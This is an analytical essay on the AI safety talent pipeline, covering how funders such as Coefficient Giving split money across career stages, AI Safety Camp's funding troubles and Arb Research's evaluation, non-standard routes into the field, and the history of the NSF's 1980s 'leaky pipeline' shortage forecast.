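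Demand for juniors could fall if agents help seniors more than they help juniors. Teichman heard that experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and produce work that someone has to rewrite. A senior researcher with a few good agents might then prefer not to take on a junior who needs her time. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher at OpenAI said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents, though the question was hypothetical.

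Agents could instead relieve the shortage of supervision. A junior who can get routine help from an agent needs less of a mentor's time, so each mentor could take on more people. There is also still work for people who can judge and correct agents' results, because agents failed to finish 65% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own in October.

OpenAI's measure of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires, so its recent hiring doesn't suggest that better agents have made safety staff unnecessary. The rise is weak evidence about demand for juniors in particular, because staff also moved over from other work and a security incident in July increased attention to safety.

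Agents are also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October at list prices, which would come to more than $500,000 over a working year. A small nonprofit might find it cheaper to hire a junior and give them a modest budget for agents.

If writing code becomes easy, the bottleneck may move to computing power, choosing experiments or checking results. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI's charts show code per contributor rising steeply while experiments per researcher have almost levelled off. This is one reader's interpretation, and the charts don't show why it happened. But an organisation in that position would gain little from another person who mainly writes code.

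Research may also be easier to automate than running programs or building organisations, which would strengthen the case for training generalists. If AI agents take over only junior research tasks, organisations that stop hiring juniors will have fewer people to promote in a few years, and the shortage of supervisors will get worse. But if agents can also do the senior work by 2028, today's juniors may never need to fill senior posts.

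## How do the models steer funding?

Coefficient Giving pays for programs at almost every stage of the pipeline. Its capacity-building team had 11 staff in March 2026, a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking capacity. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, or nearly $14 million per staff member.

Bergal has named the team's biggest grantees without giving amounts. Many of them also appear in *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, the 2026 map of suspected leaks, which helps to place them by stage:

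| Grantee | What it does | Main stages |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | Courses, dinners and reading groups | First hearing about AI safety, starting to care |
| 80,000 Hours | Articles, videos, career advice and a job board | First hearing, starting to care, choosing a job |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Conferences and support for groups | Starting to care |
| BlueDot | Introductory courses | Starting to care, building skills |
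| MATS | Research fellowship | Building skills |
| Tarbell | Journalism fellowship | Building skills |
| Constellation | Research centre in Berkeley that runs Astra | Building skills, supporting people already in the field |
| FAR.AI's events | Workshops on alignment | Starting to care, supporting people already in the field |
| LISA | Shared workspace in London | Supporting people already in the field |

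These placements are an inference, because Bergal sorts successful projects by type (content, groups, training programs and events) and doesn't say how the team divides its money between stages.

*How to spend 100x more on safety*, a set of rough notes from the prediction-market company Manifold, puts Coefficient Giving's grants over two to three years at about $60 million for MATS and $25 million for BlueDot. Even if these figures are right, they don't show that Coefficient Giving values fellowships more than courses, because fellowships cost more per person. A MATS fellow's stipend alone is $15,000, while BlueDot's 2022 course cost about £440 a student. Coefficient Giving also gave Kairos $50 million, a large investment in the earlier stages.

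### Which stages does it want more of?

The team's open call, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, aims to help new people enter the field, support those already in it, and improve discussion of AI's effects. Grants average around $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to the university's researchers.

The first two aims resemble stages, but the call sets no target for either and mentions no conversion rates. The only areas it describes as neglected are subjects. Coefficient Giving has already funded several training programs in technical alignment and thinks programs on information security or compute governance (controls on the chips used to train AI) may be scarcer. The possible shortage of security programs matches the gap between security jobs and security training in Zurek's data.

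Bergal's own wish list says more about stages, though only indirectly. It has six kinds of project:

- Written or video content about AI risk, especially for new audiences
- Retreats where promising students meet professionals
- Events that bring together people who disagree about AI
- Introductory workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics
- Large conferences for newcomers
- Programs in the San Francisco Bay Area for mid-career professionals

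None of these is a research fellowship, and most would reach people near the start of the pipeline. Bergal also thinks university groups and workshops for young people get far too little attention given their track record. Technical organisations already have more juniors than they can supervise, which may be a reason not to prioritise recruiting more students. But mid-career entrants may need less supervision, and a workshop for journalists can be useful even if none of them changes jobs.

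Readers of Bergal's post applied the funnel more directly. One expected AI to surpass top experts in 2028 and would already start to give less priority to "the earlier parts of the funnel". Answering a separate question, Bergal wrote that AI timelines were some reason to be skeptical of work with high-school students, but that other people, including some at university, often did useful work within a year. Another reader expected Anthropic's staff and investors to donate much more soon, which would leave the field short of good people and projects to fund. On that view, field-builders should recruit before the money arrives.

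Elsewhere in Coefficient Giving, grantmakers look for missing organisations. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* gives an expected total of about $1 billion in AI grants for 2026. As Muehlhauser and his colleagues came to expect powerful AI sooner, they put more effort into identifying gaps, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies, and recruiting founders to fill them. They closed one open call to make time for this work. The approach depends on finding a bottleneck but doesn't require a pipeline, since an experienced founder may never have been through one.

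### AI Safety Camp runs out of money

A program can fill its places and still struggle to find funding. AI Safety Camp participants join online teams, each working on a project proposed by a research lead, and can do so alongside a job or degree. In 2023 the camp's organisers froze a year's salary for three staff, and their operations coordinator had to leave. They ran the ninth edition, with 130 participants on 26 projects, without funding. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, they said they needed $28,000 for even a minimal version the following year.

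The Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants to individuals and small projects, had supported earlier camps. Oliver Habryka, who assessed a later application for the fund, wrote in a comment that he had looked mainly at the proposed research leads and their teams. He was excited about only a small fraction of them and considered funding just those, but he recommended against a grant. Although he still thought well of the earlier grants to the camp, he judged the new leads to be much weaker, so he didn't think the camp's past results were a good guide to its future.

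Habryka, the only funder who explained his decision, was judging the quality of the camp's projects. He cited no conversion rate and didn't claim that the field had enough early-stage programs, so the camp's trouble doesn't show that funders had turned away from the top of the funnel.

### What did Arb Research find?

The camp's organisers commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin (2024) disclosed that Yagudin and Arb's other director had attended the camp. Holton, who had not attended, investigated independently, though the organisers could comment on a draft.

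Arb surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, about 10% of the total. Because this group was small and self-selected, Arb also looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Holton then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have published on AI anyway. That left eight of the 101 people, or 7.9%, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

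In the survey, four of the 24 respondents said that the camp had been pivotal. If it changed nobody else's career, the rate was 4 out of 249 participants, or 1.6%. Holton gave more weight to the career search and settled on 5–10%, with 70% confidence. The cost per new researcher then depends on the camp's budget, assuming 100 participants a year:

| Yearly budget | If 10% become new researchers | If 5% do |
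|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Arb's headline figure of $12,000–30,000 uses only the two middle results from a tenfold range. Eight of 101 people succeeded, so from chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. At the survey's minimum rate of 1.6%, a $300,000 camp would cost nearly $190,000 per researcher. The estimates also combine the organisers' proposed budgets for future camps with the success rate of past ones.

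The bigger uncertainty is whether the eight people needed the camp. Arb had no comparison group, and applicants were already interested in AI safety. The method also misses people who went into policy or operations and published nothing. Holton expected to find almost no one whose career the camp had changed, but several clear cases surprised him. The assessment is decent evidence that the camp changed some careers, but weak evidence about how many.

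### Can a funder compare the price of a researcher?

Arb compared the camp's cost with that of Long-Term Future Fund grants for people learning research skills, which averaged $53,000 a year. Even if every grant produced a researcher who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, the camp looked similar in cost or cheaper. Arb also compared a rough cost of $40,000 for creating a researcher with $80,000 for supporting an existing one for a year, and tentatively favoured creating new ones.

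Kidd objected that this was a false choice, since new researchers usually need someone to pay for their work and funders need researchers to support. He also noted that some people had gone through the camp before MATS, which makes it hard to divide the credit. Holton agreed that the two programs were complements, so nobody could cleanly compare their costs per researcher. His assessment had mentioned this briefly, but its headline figure still encourages readers to make the comparison.

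An invented example shows what can go wrong. A camp costs $100,000 and takes 100 people. Ten of them go on to a fellowship that costs $500,000, and all ten become researchers. None would have done so without both programs.

| | Cost | Researchers it can claim | Apparent cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp | $100,000 | 10 | $10,000 |
| Fellowship | $500,000 | 10 | $50,000 |
| Both together | $600,000 | 10 | $60,000 |

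Each program's claim is true, because the field would lose ten researchers if either one closed. But the two claims add up to 20 researchers, and there are only ten. A funder who saw that the camp cost a fifth as much might close the fellowship and give the camp all $600,000. The camp could then take 600 people, but none would become researchers.

The Shapley value, which Kidd mentioned, shares credit by averaging what each program adds over every order in which the programs could have started. If the camp starts first, it adds nobody and the fellowship then adds ten. If the fellowship starts first, the camp adds the ten. Each program gets credit for five researchers, at $20,000 per researcher for the camp and $100,000 for the fellowship. The total is now correct, but the camp still looks five times cheaper, and closing the fellowship would still lose all ten researchers. A funder needs to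 know what another dollar would do at each stage, which depends on where there is room.

Marius Hobbhahn's career is a real example of overlapping credit. He credits MATS with making Apollo possible, but he attended AI Safety Camp first, and it influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety. He also credits personal grants with making the career change feel financially responsible. He thought MATS had more impact than the camp, but guessed that MATS cost about 50 times as much and recommended keeping the camp going.

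### What does counting careers reward?

A program that has to report how many participants enter the field has a reason to choose people who are already likely to enter it. Imagine a fellowship with 20 places and two groups of applicants. In the committed group, 18 of every 20 would enter the field without the fellowship and 19 would enter with it. In the undecided group, two of every 20 would enter without it and eight with it. Choosing the committed group would let the fellowship advertise a 95% success rate while adding only one person to the field, whereas choosing the undecided group would give it a 40% rate and add six.

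Arb tried to correct for this by excluding people with research experience. But if funders rewarded programs on that basis, the programs would have a reason to reject experienced applicants, including some who would do the best work. Programs would also get no credit for getting someone into the field sooner.

Delay creates another bias, toward programs whose participants can take jobs sooner. If a funder supports a student group and a fellowship in January 2025 and reviews both at the end of 2026, the fellows have had more than a year to find jobs, while the group's first-year students are still at university. The fellowship looks better even if the group will eventually add more people to the field. Waiting longer doesn't fully solve the problem, because a program may change in the meantime. Holton studied the fourth to sixth camps partly because their participants had had time to publish,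 but by then Habryka thought the camp had got worse.

Some measures favour the earlier stages. Cost per researcher can make a cheap early program look like a bargain, as in the example of the invented camp, and respondents to the 2023 survey of career influences credited university groups far more often than MATS. A funder's choice of measure could therefore determine which stage appears to deserve the money.

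Counting people also treats every researcher as equally valuable. One critic of the camp argued that a few researchers do most of the important work, so an evaluator should estimate the total value of recent alumni's research. An organiser accepted that this mattered and pointed to successful alumni such as Hobbhahn, but admitted it was hard to know how they would have done without the camp. The organiser also argued that MATS inevitably misses some promising people, and that a program with a lower bar can find some of them.

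### How do funders justify relying on judgement?

Bergal doesn't claim to have a rigorous method for comparing field-building with research or policy work. Her team uses surveys, conversations with people in the field and its own assessment of what is needed. She also considers whether programs could do harm, for example by misrepresenting ideas or giving influence to people who make the field worse. Arb assumed in its calculation that the camp did no harm.

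Muehlhauser adds that Coefficient Giving has followed the results of hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and has access to private information about grantees. A good organisation may go without a grant because its next project looks like a worse use of the money than the alternatives, because it is trying to find other funders, or because no grantmaker has had time to look. So a program's lack of funding is weak evidence that Coefficient Giving thinks its stage of the pipeline is unimportant.

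Judgement can account for quality and timing, unlike a headcount, but outsiders have little way to check it. Insiders can also be wrong. Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood Research, told Bergal that following a rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days would have turned out badly.

Kidd instead proposes judging each program on its own stage, by its cost, the time it saves participants and the mentor time it uses. Funders would then give more to the stages that most limit the supply of people to later ones. This avoids crediting one program with a whole career, but it requires reliable evidence of which stages those are. An organiser of AI Safety Camp rejected the idea because people don't move through programs in a fixed order. Participants arrive with very different levels of experience, and one of the previous year's research leads had returned as a participant in someone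 else's project.

AI Safety Camp survived because of individual donors. By late 2024 they had helped cover back pay and salaries for the tenth edition, according to an organiser's update on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. That edition drew 405 applications, 65% more than the one before, but the camp still said it couldn't continue without private donations.

AI Safety Camp sought $126,000 for the basic costs of its twelfth edition, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations up to a limit. The appeal quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who has advised that fund three times, as saying he would start with the camp if he were backing a talent funnel. Mowshowitz treats talent funnels as a category of charity, but his reason for choosing the camp was its reputation. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he says the fund received more high-quality applications than in previous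 years, many from organisations growing beyond what it could support.

The camp can no longer rely on its old funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, because the fund's managers have decided to close it. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* now offers grants, typically of $10,000–150,000, which would cover the camp's basic costs. However, it mainly supports new projects, so the camp, which is entering its twelfth edition, may have to propose something new to qualify.

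## Who enters AI safety by other routes?

AI Safety Camp's organiser objected that people don't move through programs in a fixed order, and many careers support this. Some people skip stages, repeat them or go back to earlier ones. Others bring a skill from another field, or leave and later return. Several of the best-documented examples come from stories Asya Bergal collected to argue for field-building. They show which routes are possible, but not how many people take each one.

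### Skipping stages

One of Bergal's examples, Max, had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but he didn't know that anyone was trying to make it go well. In college he learned practical machine learning, and in 2022 he went to a small workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone he met there offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood Research's bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to stay three days but stayed six weeks. The teaching led to an internship at Redwood, and a contact from the internship had offered him a job by the time he graduated. He wouldn't appear on a list of the bootcamp's students, because he joined as a teacher.

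Ryan Kidd began on the standard route and then left it. During a physics PhD, he took the first online alignment course, applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations and joined the MATS trial. While still a participant, he sent an organiser a document explaining how he would improve the program, and the organisers invited him to join them. He has co-led MATS since late 2022.

After years of preparation, Marius Hobbhahn skipped the last stage of the pipeline, finding a job, and founded an organisation instead. Someone gave him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then took a master's degree and began a PhD in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. In 2022 a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for safety research alongside the PhD. He paused the PhD to do MATS in early 2023, concluded that nobody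 was testing models for deceptive behaviour, and founded Apollo Research. A follow-up three years after he received the book would have found a student with no position in the field.

### Going back, and leaving and returning

Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took BlueDot's strategy course. A grant from Coefficient Giving then let her leave her job and take a master's degree to prepare for AI safety research. This move from work back to university reverses the order shown in a pipeline diagram.

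Catherine, another of Bergal's examples, repeated the fellowship stage. She did the ERA fellowship after someone in Oxford's effective altruism group told her to apply, and then did GovAI's, which she found even more helpful. Only about one in eight of the fellows in Clay's dataset had done an earlier fellowship. Roman, who drew the 2026 map of suspected leaks, thinks most people who go from fellowship to fellowship are applying for jobs and not getting them. He suspects that many would do better to learn something the fellowships don't teach.

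Rachel left AI safety and later came back. She started an effective altruism group at her university and took a semester off to study AI safety, but decided that research didn't interest her and worked as a web developer. After running a conference in 2024, she started The Curve, an event that brings together people who disagree about AI, and she now works on other field-building projects. Anyone who followed up with her while she was a web developer would have counted her as lost to the field.

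### Moving sideways from another field

80,000 Hours hired Aric when it began making videos, partly because he had acted in film and television. He had already taught at the Atlas Fellowship and worked on several short community-building projects, so he wasn't a complete outsider. One of the people who hired him knew him from his teaching at Atlas.

*From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (Jim, 2025) describes a sideways move in much more detail. Jim was a 57-year-old urban planning consultant, a year from possible retirement, when conversations with his son made him worry about AI. He had last applied for a job in 1994. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on the change and held roughly 140 one-to-one conversations. Job applications took 11% of that time, and most of the rest went on courses, career coaching, podcasts and conferences.

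Jim sent 24 applications in 2024 and 27 in the first four months of 2025. He reports 50 rejections, and in June 2025 he became operations director at MATS. About 2% of his applications succeeded, a rate that would look hopeless to anyone who didn't know that one person had sent them all.

Jim writes that his core skills had barely changed since he began. He had gained an understanding of the field's language and organisations, and three references from people in the field. He earned those through contract work for the Centre for Effective Altruism and an incubator for new AI safety organisations. He also spent six months as the unpaid, part-time chief operating officer of a research start-up he had met through the incubator. He acknowledges that he could afford all this because he had savings, a supportive family and part-time work.

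Other sideways moves are unfinished. The mid-career grantmaker who became serious about AI safety after seeing a job advertisement on LinkedIn was still working outside the field when describing the experience. The job was at Coefficient Giving, where a college classmate worked. The classmate encouraged the grantmaker to apply and shared links to career-advice organisations. Coefficient Giving's rejection letter gave detailed feedback but no suggestions about where to go next. After the rejection, the grantmaker began to follow up the classmate's links, and the classmate stayed in touch. The grantmaker thought there was very little chance they would have continued without that help.

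*Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* is by a freelance web designer who was still looking for a way into the field in mid-2026. The designer's interest began in late 2025, when an algorithm recommended a video about the "AI 2027" scenario.

### Interviews with experienced professionals

In 2026, two people who were changing careers themselves interviewed 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people who ran organisations or matched candidates with jobs. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience, called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. They came from technology, policy, operations, law, consulting and communications.

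As in their earlier study of employers who hire generalists, the interviewers sorted what people said into themes and compared the themes across interviews. Most of the professionals volunteered because of that earlier study, which argued that people like them had no reliable way into the field. The sample therefore probably has a higher share of frustrated applicants than the field as a whole. The interviewers also didn't separate people who had already found work from those still looking, so this study can't provide a conversion rate.

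It is most useful for its details of what went wrong. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Another completed weeks of tests and then met a final interviewer who hadn't seen the results. Five people described job advertisements that combined several functions in one role, and four found that the job titles didn't match those used in other industries.

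Nine applicants also said they couldn't tell which signals mattered. A product specialist with ten years' experience was advised to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what kind of project would count. Five of the people involved in hiring described questions about values that really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Three organisations said they had trouble judging qualifications from elsewhere.

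Seven of the 18 felt at some point that they couldn't keep going. Five had started something of their own, such as a consultancy or a new organisation, and three more were considering it. Others in the same position go into related work. One senior professional, commenting on a proposal to train generalists, said that moving into corporate AI governance would be easier and probably better paid, but seemed less useful. Someone who made that move would count as a loss in a pipeline model, although they might still do some good.

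Employers had mixed experiences with applicants. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager said that each round usually produced at least 20 people who looked ready to advance immediately. But other employers met candidates who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs, and one organisation found that people with impressive backgrounds in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. The best performer there had a less obviously relevant background. Neither a long career elsewhere nor the lack of a familiar background is therefore strong evidence by itself of how well an applicant will perform.

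### Do fellowships suit people in mid-career?

A field-builder argued in 2026 that the main way into AI safety fails mid-career entrants because it was designed for beginners. An established professional who joins a fellowship has to leave a job, take a large pay cut and spend three months on something unfamiliar, with no guarantee of work afterwards. Many fellowships also require people to move, which is harder for someone with children or a mortgage than for a student.

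Suppose an engineer who earns $150,000 a year leaves her job for a 12-week fellowship that pays $15,000. She gives up about $35,000 in salary, so the fellowship costs her about $20,000. If she then spends six months looking for a job, she loses another $75,000. A quick decision from an employer could therefore save her more than a higher stipend would.

GovAI accepts established professionals, and ML4Good says it especially wants people from early to late career at its bootcamps. Its spring 2026 camps lasted nine days, short enough for many people to attend during annual leave. But participants still face another application and a long job search afterwards.

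Under the field-builder's alternative, organisers would look for people with an outstanding record in another field and invite them to a short workshop. Those who decided to change careers would receive a grant. Someone would then match them with jobs, or with a co-founder or advisers who knew AI safety well enough to choose a good project.

The first step has already been tried at an event called Praxis. Its organisers used competition results to find the most successful debaters of the past decade and invited them without requiring an application. The debaters did some reading and attended two days of talks and discussions, and the organisers then helped those who were interested apply for places in the field. The proposal recommends covering many subjects at such workshops, since someone unmoved by technical alignment might care about AI and biological weapons. It gives no figures on how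 many debaters changed careers.

There is also money for the second step. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 84 career transition grants worth $5.3 million in total, or about $63,000 each, which would cover two-thirds of the engineer's loss in the example. According to BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, applicants don't have to show that they couldn't change careers without the money, but they do have to explain what it would change, such as letting them start sooner or work full-time. This is sensible for a funder that cares about speed, but it means the number of grants can't be read as the number of people added to the field.

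One reader doubted that organisers could tell before a workshop who was committed to reducing the risks from AI. The reader thought some obstacles were useful because they filtered out uncommitted people, but accepted that family duties can stop even very committed people. Inviting champion debaters was also risky, since they might argue very persuasively for the wrong strategy.

### How much does a newcomer need to know?

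The proposal assumes that an experienced professional can learn enough about AI safety from roughly a week of reading and a weekend workshop. Employers often reply that their jobs need much deeper knowledge. A new grantmaker, for example, has to judge which research plans are promising and what other funders are likely to support. An Open Philanthropy staff member, speaking personally, warned that a newcomer from finance or venture capital could need much longer to reach this level than to learn the basic concepts.

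A field-builder who had met dozens of these professionals at conferences believed that missing context explained many early rejections. One highly skilled newcomer applied to be Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, failed in the first round and couldn't see why. After attending a conference, they said, "Oh, I get it now." The field-builder thought context mattered most in field-building, fundraising, management and broad strategy, and less in operations, communications, information security and some experimental research.

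Employers disagree about what counts as context. A hiring manager at a small governance organisation expected applicants to have thought seriously about AI risk, but didn't care whether they knew the community's vocabulary or its well-known figures. Some screening has little to do with knowledge. A public health professional with more than 20 years' experience had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, although public health staff often have to act quickly with little information.

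*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) gives some support to the more optimistic view. Several of the leaders surveyed said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could provide enough context for talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, to get jobs outside technical research. The leaders also had trouble finding chiefs of staff and people with policy experience. But they may be less willing to hire someone on the basis of a course than to say that a course can be enough, and the survey didn't cover whom their organisations went on to hire.

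The earlier study of employers describes one organisation that hired a senior professional with no experience of AI safety to build relationships with outside institutions. The newcomer learned enough about the field within weeks and, by the organisation's account, made a large difference. The study found no agreement on whether research managers need a research background. One person thought that a strong project manager would struggle without one, and another thought that seniority mattered more.

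### Advice services and their results

Several organisations that don't run full-time fellowships help experienced people change careers. Successif's *Join our AI program* argues that these people have useful networks and could mentor junior staff, which the field needs. Successif reserves most of its one-to-one advice for people moving into AI work. High Impact Professionals and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) help people move into any cause they consider important.

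| Service | What it provides | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Successif | Individual advice, mainly for people moving into AI | More than 400 sessions with over 200 people |
| High Impact Professionals' accelerator | Free six-week program | 79 of 359 participants moved into "high-impact careers" |
| CEA's career bootcamp | Help with choosing a path, feedback on plans and contacts | 137 graduates in the first year |

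The figures in Successif's *Challenges from career transitions and what to expect* measure how much advice Successif has given, not how many people found work. The bootcamp's figure has the same limit. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Career Bootcamp Lead*, a 2026 job advertisement, reports that the program's first public launch drew 713 applications, so demand is high. According to the Centre, graduates rated their likelihood of recommending the program between 7.9 and 9.1 out of 10. The Centre hoped to more than double the number of graduates in 2026. The advertisement names employers such as GovAI and Coefficient Giving, but this doesn't show what share of the 137 changed jobs.

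High Impact Professionals comes closest to reporting a conversion rate. Its *Applications Open for HIP’s Impact Accelerator Program* reports 79 successes from the first seven rounds, or 22% of participants. An earlier funding appeal, *Impact Accelerator Program*, reported 16 successes among 49 people, or 33%. If the later total includes all of those, at most 63 of the other 310 participants (20%) had changed careers. More recent participants had less time to find a job, which may explain the lower rate even if the program was just as effective. The program may also have begun to admit people who were further from changing careers.

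Neither rate is specific to AI safety. The successes include people who founded charities and some who started companies to donate the profits. In its summary of 2025, High Impact Professionals said it had removed a small number of promised career changes from its earlier totals because they never happened. Few programs admit this, and the correction makes the remaining figures more credible.

According to the same summary, the organisation supported more than 50 career changes in 2025 with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff and many volunteers. The summary values the organisation's work that year at $2.5 million, or 16.2 times what it spent, which implies a budget of about $154,000. That is at most roughly $3,000 per career change, since some of the money may have gone on other work. This figure excludes the participants' own time, which would total more than 18 years of full-time work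 if 50 people each spent 740 hours, as Jim had by the end of 2024.

Several organisations could count Jim's move to MATS in their totals. He used Successif, High Impact Professionals, 80,000 Hours and Consultants for Impact, and met his most useful contacts through the incubator. He didn't think the exact combination was essential, so it isn't clear that any one of them was necessary.

There is no comparison group to settle the question. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* covered 17 programs but not Successif, High Impact Professionals or CEA's bootcamp, so these services have had even less outside scrutiny than the fellowships. Even so, Coefficient Giving made 28 grants in a funding round meant to focus on mid-career and senior professionals across all its cause areas. Career advice was the most common type of project, but most of the money went to fellowships and structured placements.

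### Do these careers refute the pipeline model?

A pipeline can have more than one entrance. Jim joined at the job stage, much as a student can transfer into the third year of a degree, and his career doesn't show that the earlier stages are useless to other people. But anyone who uses the model to estimate how many people enter the field will get the wrong answer if they count only the standard route.

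Suppose 120 people start their first AI safety job in a given year:

| Route | People |
|---|---|
| Course and fellowship | 50 |
| Fellowship only | 15 |
| Course only | 25 |
| Neither | 30 |

A field-builder who followed only people who had done a course and then a fellowship would count 50 of the 120 entrants. Adding the 65 people the fellowships could claim to the 75 the courses could claim would give 140, which is too many. That sum counts twice the 50 people who did both, though it also leaves out the 30 who did neither.

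Skipped stages distort conversion rates as well. If 100 people finish a course, 20 of them start a fellowship and another 10 go straight into jobs, the drop-off between course and fellowship is 80%. But 10 of those 80 people already have the jobs the fellowship was meant to lead to. Measuring the share who have a job after two years would count them correctly, though it would still miss someone like Rachel if she was away at the time.

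People who enter by other routes can also affect those on the standard route. If employers have only 120 posts, the 30 outsiders take jobs that some fellows might have filled. But if the outsiders are managers who can supervise junior staff, employers may be able to hire more fellows.

Jim's career doesn't fit another of the model's assumptions, that each stage teaches the skills needed for the next. He already had the skills, and the courses and conferences gave him contacts, references and confidence. A field-builder who saw only that he had taken three courses before getting a job might conclude that people like him need more teaching, though an introduction to the right employer might have saved him a year.

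Nobody seems to have published how many people working in AI safety came by each route. The 2023 survey of career influences asked what had affected people's careers, but not which programs they had attended or in what order. Data from job advertisements would miss the many experienced people who never answer one. One person familiar with hiring in effective altruism guessed that more than 80% of senior hires happen without a public advertisement, compared with about 20% of junior ones. Employers could collect better evidence by asking new staff what they did before, which programs they took and when they first looked for work in the field.

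## What did research on science careers find about the "leaky pipeline"?

Researchers in the United States have argued since the 1980s about whether careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) follow a single route. They have national surveys of tens of thousands of people, so they can answer questions that nobody in AI safety can yet. The surveys show that many scientists and engineers entered the field late. They also show that one well-known leak, the loss of people between a first degree and a PhD, stopped affecting women more than men in the 1990s.

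### The missing 675,000

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds research, adopted pipeline models in the 1970s. It relied on them more in the 1980s, when politicians feared falling behind Japan. In 1984 the White House's science office asked NSF analysts to compare the supply of scientists and engineers with the demand for them.

In April 1987 the analysts published *The Science and Engineering Pipeline* and sent it to more than 2,000 people. The study described people flowing through a pipeline from undergraduate education to jobs, according to General Accounting Office testimony to Congress, *Review Process for the National Science Foundation's Science and Engineering Pipeline Study* (Wells, 1992). The study projected a shortfall of 692,000 bachelor's degrees between 1985 and 2010. Later drafts projected a shortfall of 675,000 by 2006, the figure that became famous.

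*Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* (Mervis, 1991) explains how the NSF predicted a shortage. The number of college-age Americans had peaked in the early 1980s and would fall through most of the 1990s. Peter House, who led the analysis, assumed that the share graduating in science or engineering would stay at its usual 4–5%. He treated the record number of graduates in 1984–86 as the number the country would need.

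Suppose, using invented round numbers, that 4 million people turn 22 in the record year and 5% of them graduate in science, which makes 200,000 graduates. If only 3.2 million people turn 22 in a later year, the same 5% makes 160,000. That is a shortfall of 40,000, and 17 such years add up to 680,000. The calculation doesn't include how many graduates employers want. The shortfall would disappear if 6.25% of the smaller group chose science, or if employers wanted only 160,000 graduates.

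NSF used "shortfall" to mean the gap between an expected value and an actual one, but most people took it to mean a shortage of workers. The number also changed as people repeated it. Marr, in *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s*, includes a table that follows it from NSF to a local newspaper:

| Where the number appeared | Shortfall | By when |
|---|---|---|
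| NSF working drafts | 540,000, then 675,000 | 2000, then 2006 |
| Task force set up by Congress, 1988 | 560,000 | 2010 |
| *Chronicle of Higher Education*, 1989 | 560,000 | 2000 |
| Women's College Coalition, 1989 | 750,000 | 2000 |
| *Frederick Post*, Maryland, 1990 | 750,000 | 2000 |

In 1990 Congress cited the 675,000 figure in a science education law as a reason to spend more, but changed the date to 2000.

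At a meeting in January 1991, the Yale statistician Edward Tufte objected that House was comparing the slopes of two curves with different starting points, 200,000 degrees and 800,000. House said at the same meeting that his staff had refused to break the forecast down by field because "the numbers were so weak". NSF later gave Congress a list of nine people it said had reviewed the 1987 study. When Wells and his colleagues contacted them, eight said they had given no formal comments and the ninth couldn't remember, and NSF officials explained that by "review" they had meant "professional interaction".

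The shortage was projected to begin in the late 1980s, but experts told a congressional hearing in April 1992 that it had "never materialized" and that many fields had too many trained workers (West, 1992, *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed*). House replied that he had described a hypothetical situation and had never meant to forecast supply and demand. But he and a colleague had written in a book that the shortfall had helped justify President Reagan's proposal to double NSF's budget. Walter Massey, by then NSF's director, agreed that others had used the projection "well beyond its limited utility".

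In 1985, NSF analyst Myles Boylan pointed out in a draft, which Marr reproduces, that trained people leave and return to science jobs every year, and that nobody measured these moves properly. New graduates made up less than 8% of the supply of scientists and engineers in 1982. The forecast therefore left out most of the people who could fill a vacancy, including those who had trained years earlier and might return if employers offered more.

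Pipeline charts also made it easy to mistake a low conversion rate for a shortage. American Scientist's *The Pipeline* describes a 1990 chart that began with 4 million students and ended with the 9,700, or 0.24%, who were expected to earn a PhD in science or engineering. That rate can't show a shortage without an estimate of how many PhDs employers would hire.

Forecasters repeatedly had trouble predicting supply and demand for scientists. A 1993 review cited by the National Research Council found serious flaws in virtually all the models used. In the late 1990s, technology companies complained of a shortage and won a tripling of visas for skilled workers, but Teitelbaum (2007) notes that the increase began in 2001, just as the industry went into a slump. Forecasts can also affect the outcome they predict. Allan Bromley, the president's science adviser, worried in 1991 that students would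 crowd into whichever fields had a predicted shortage.

### From a shortage to a leak

The predicted shortage of scientists gave policymakers a reason to look for people whom science was losing. They focused on women and ethnic minorities because they thought too few white men were choosing science to fill the gap. The "leaky pipeline" metaphor outlasted the forecast and was then used mainly to explain why so few women held senior posts. Smaglik's article in *The Scientist*, *Exodus of Women From Science Is Jeopardizing Recent Gains*, reported that speakers at a conference in New York called that period the "leaky pipe" era because women were leaving every level of academic science faster than men.

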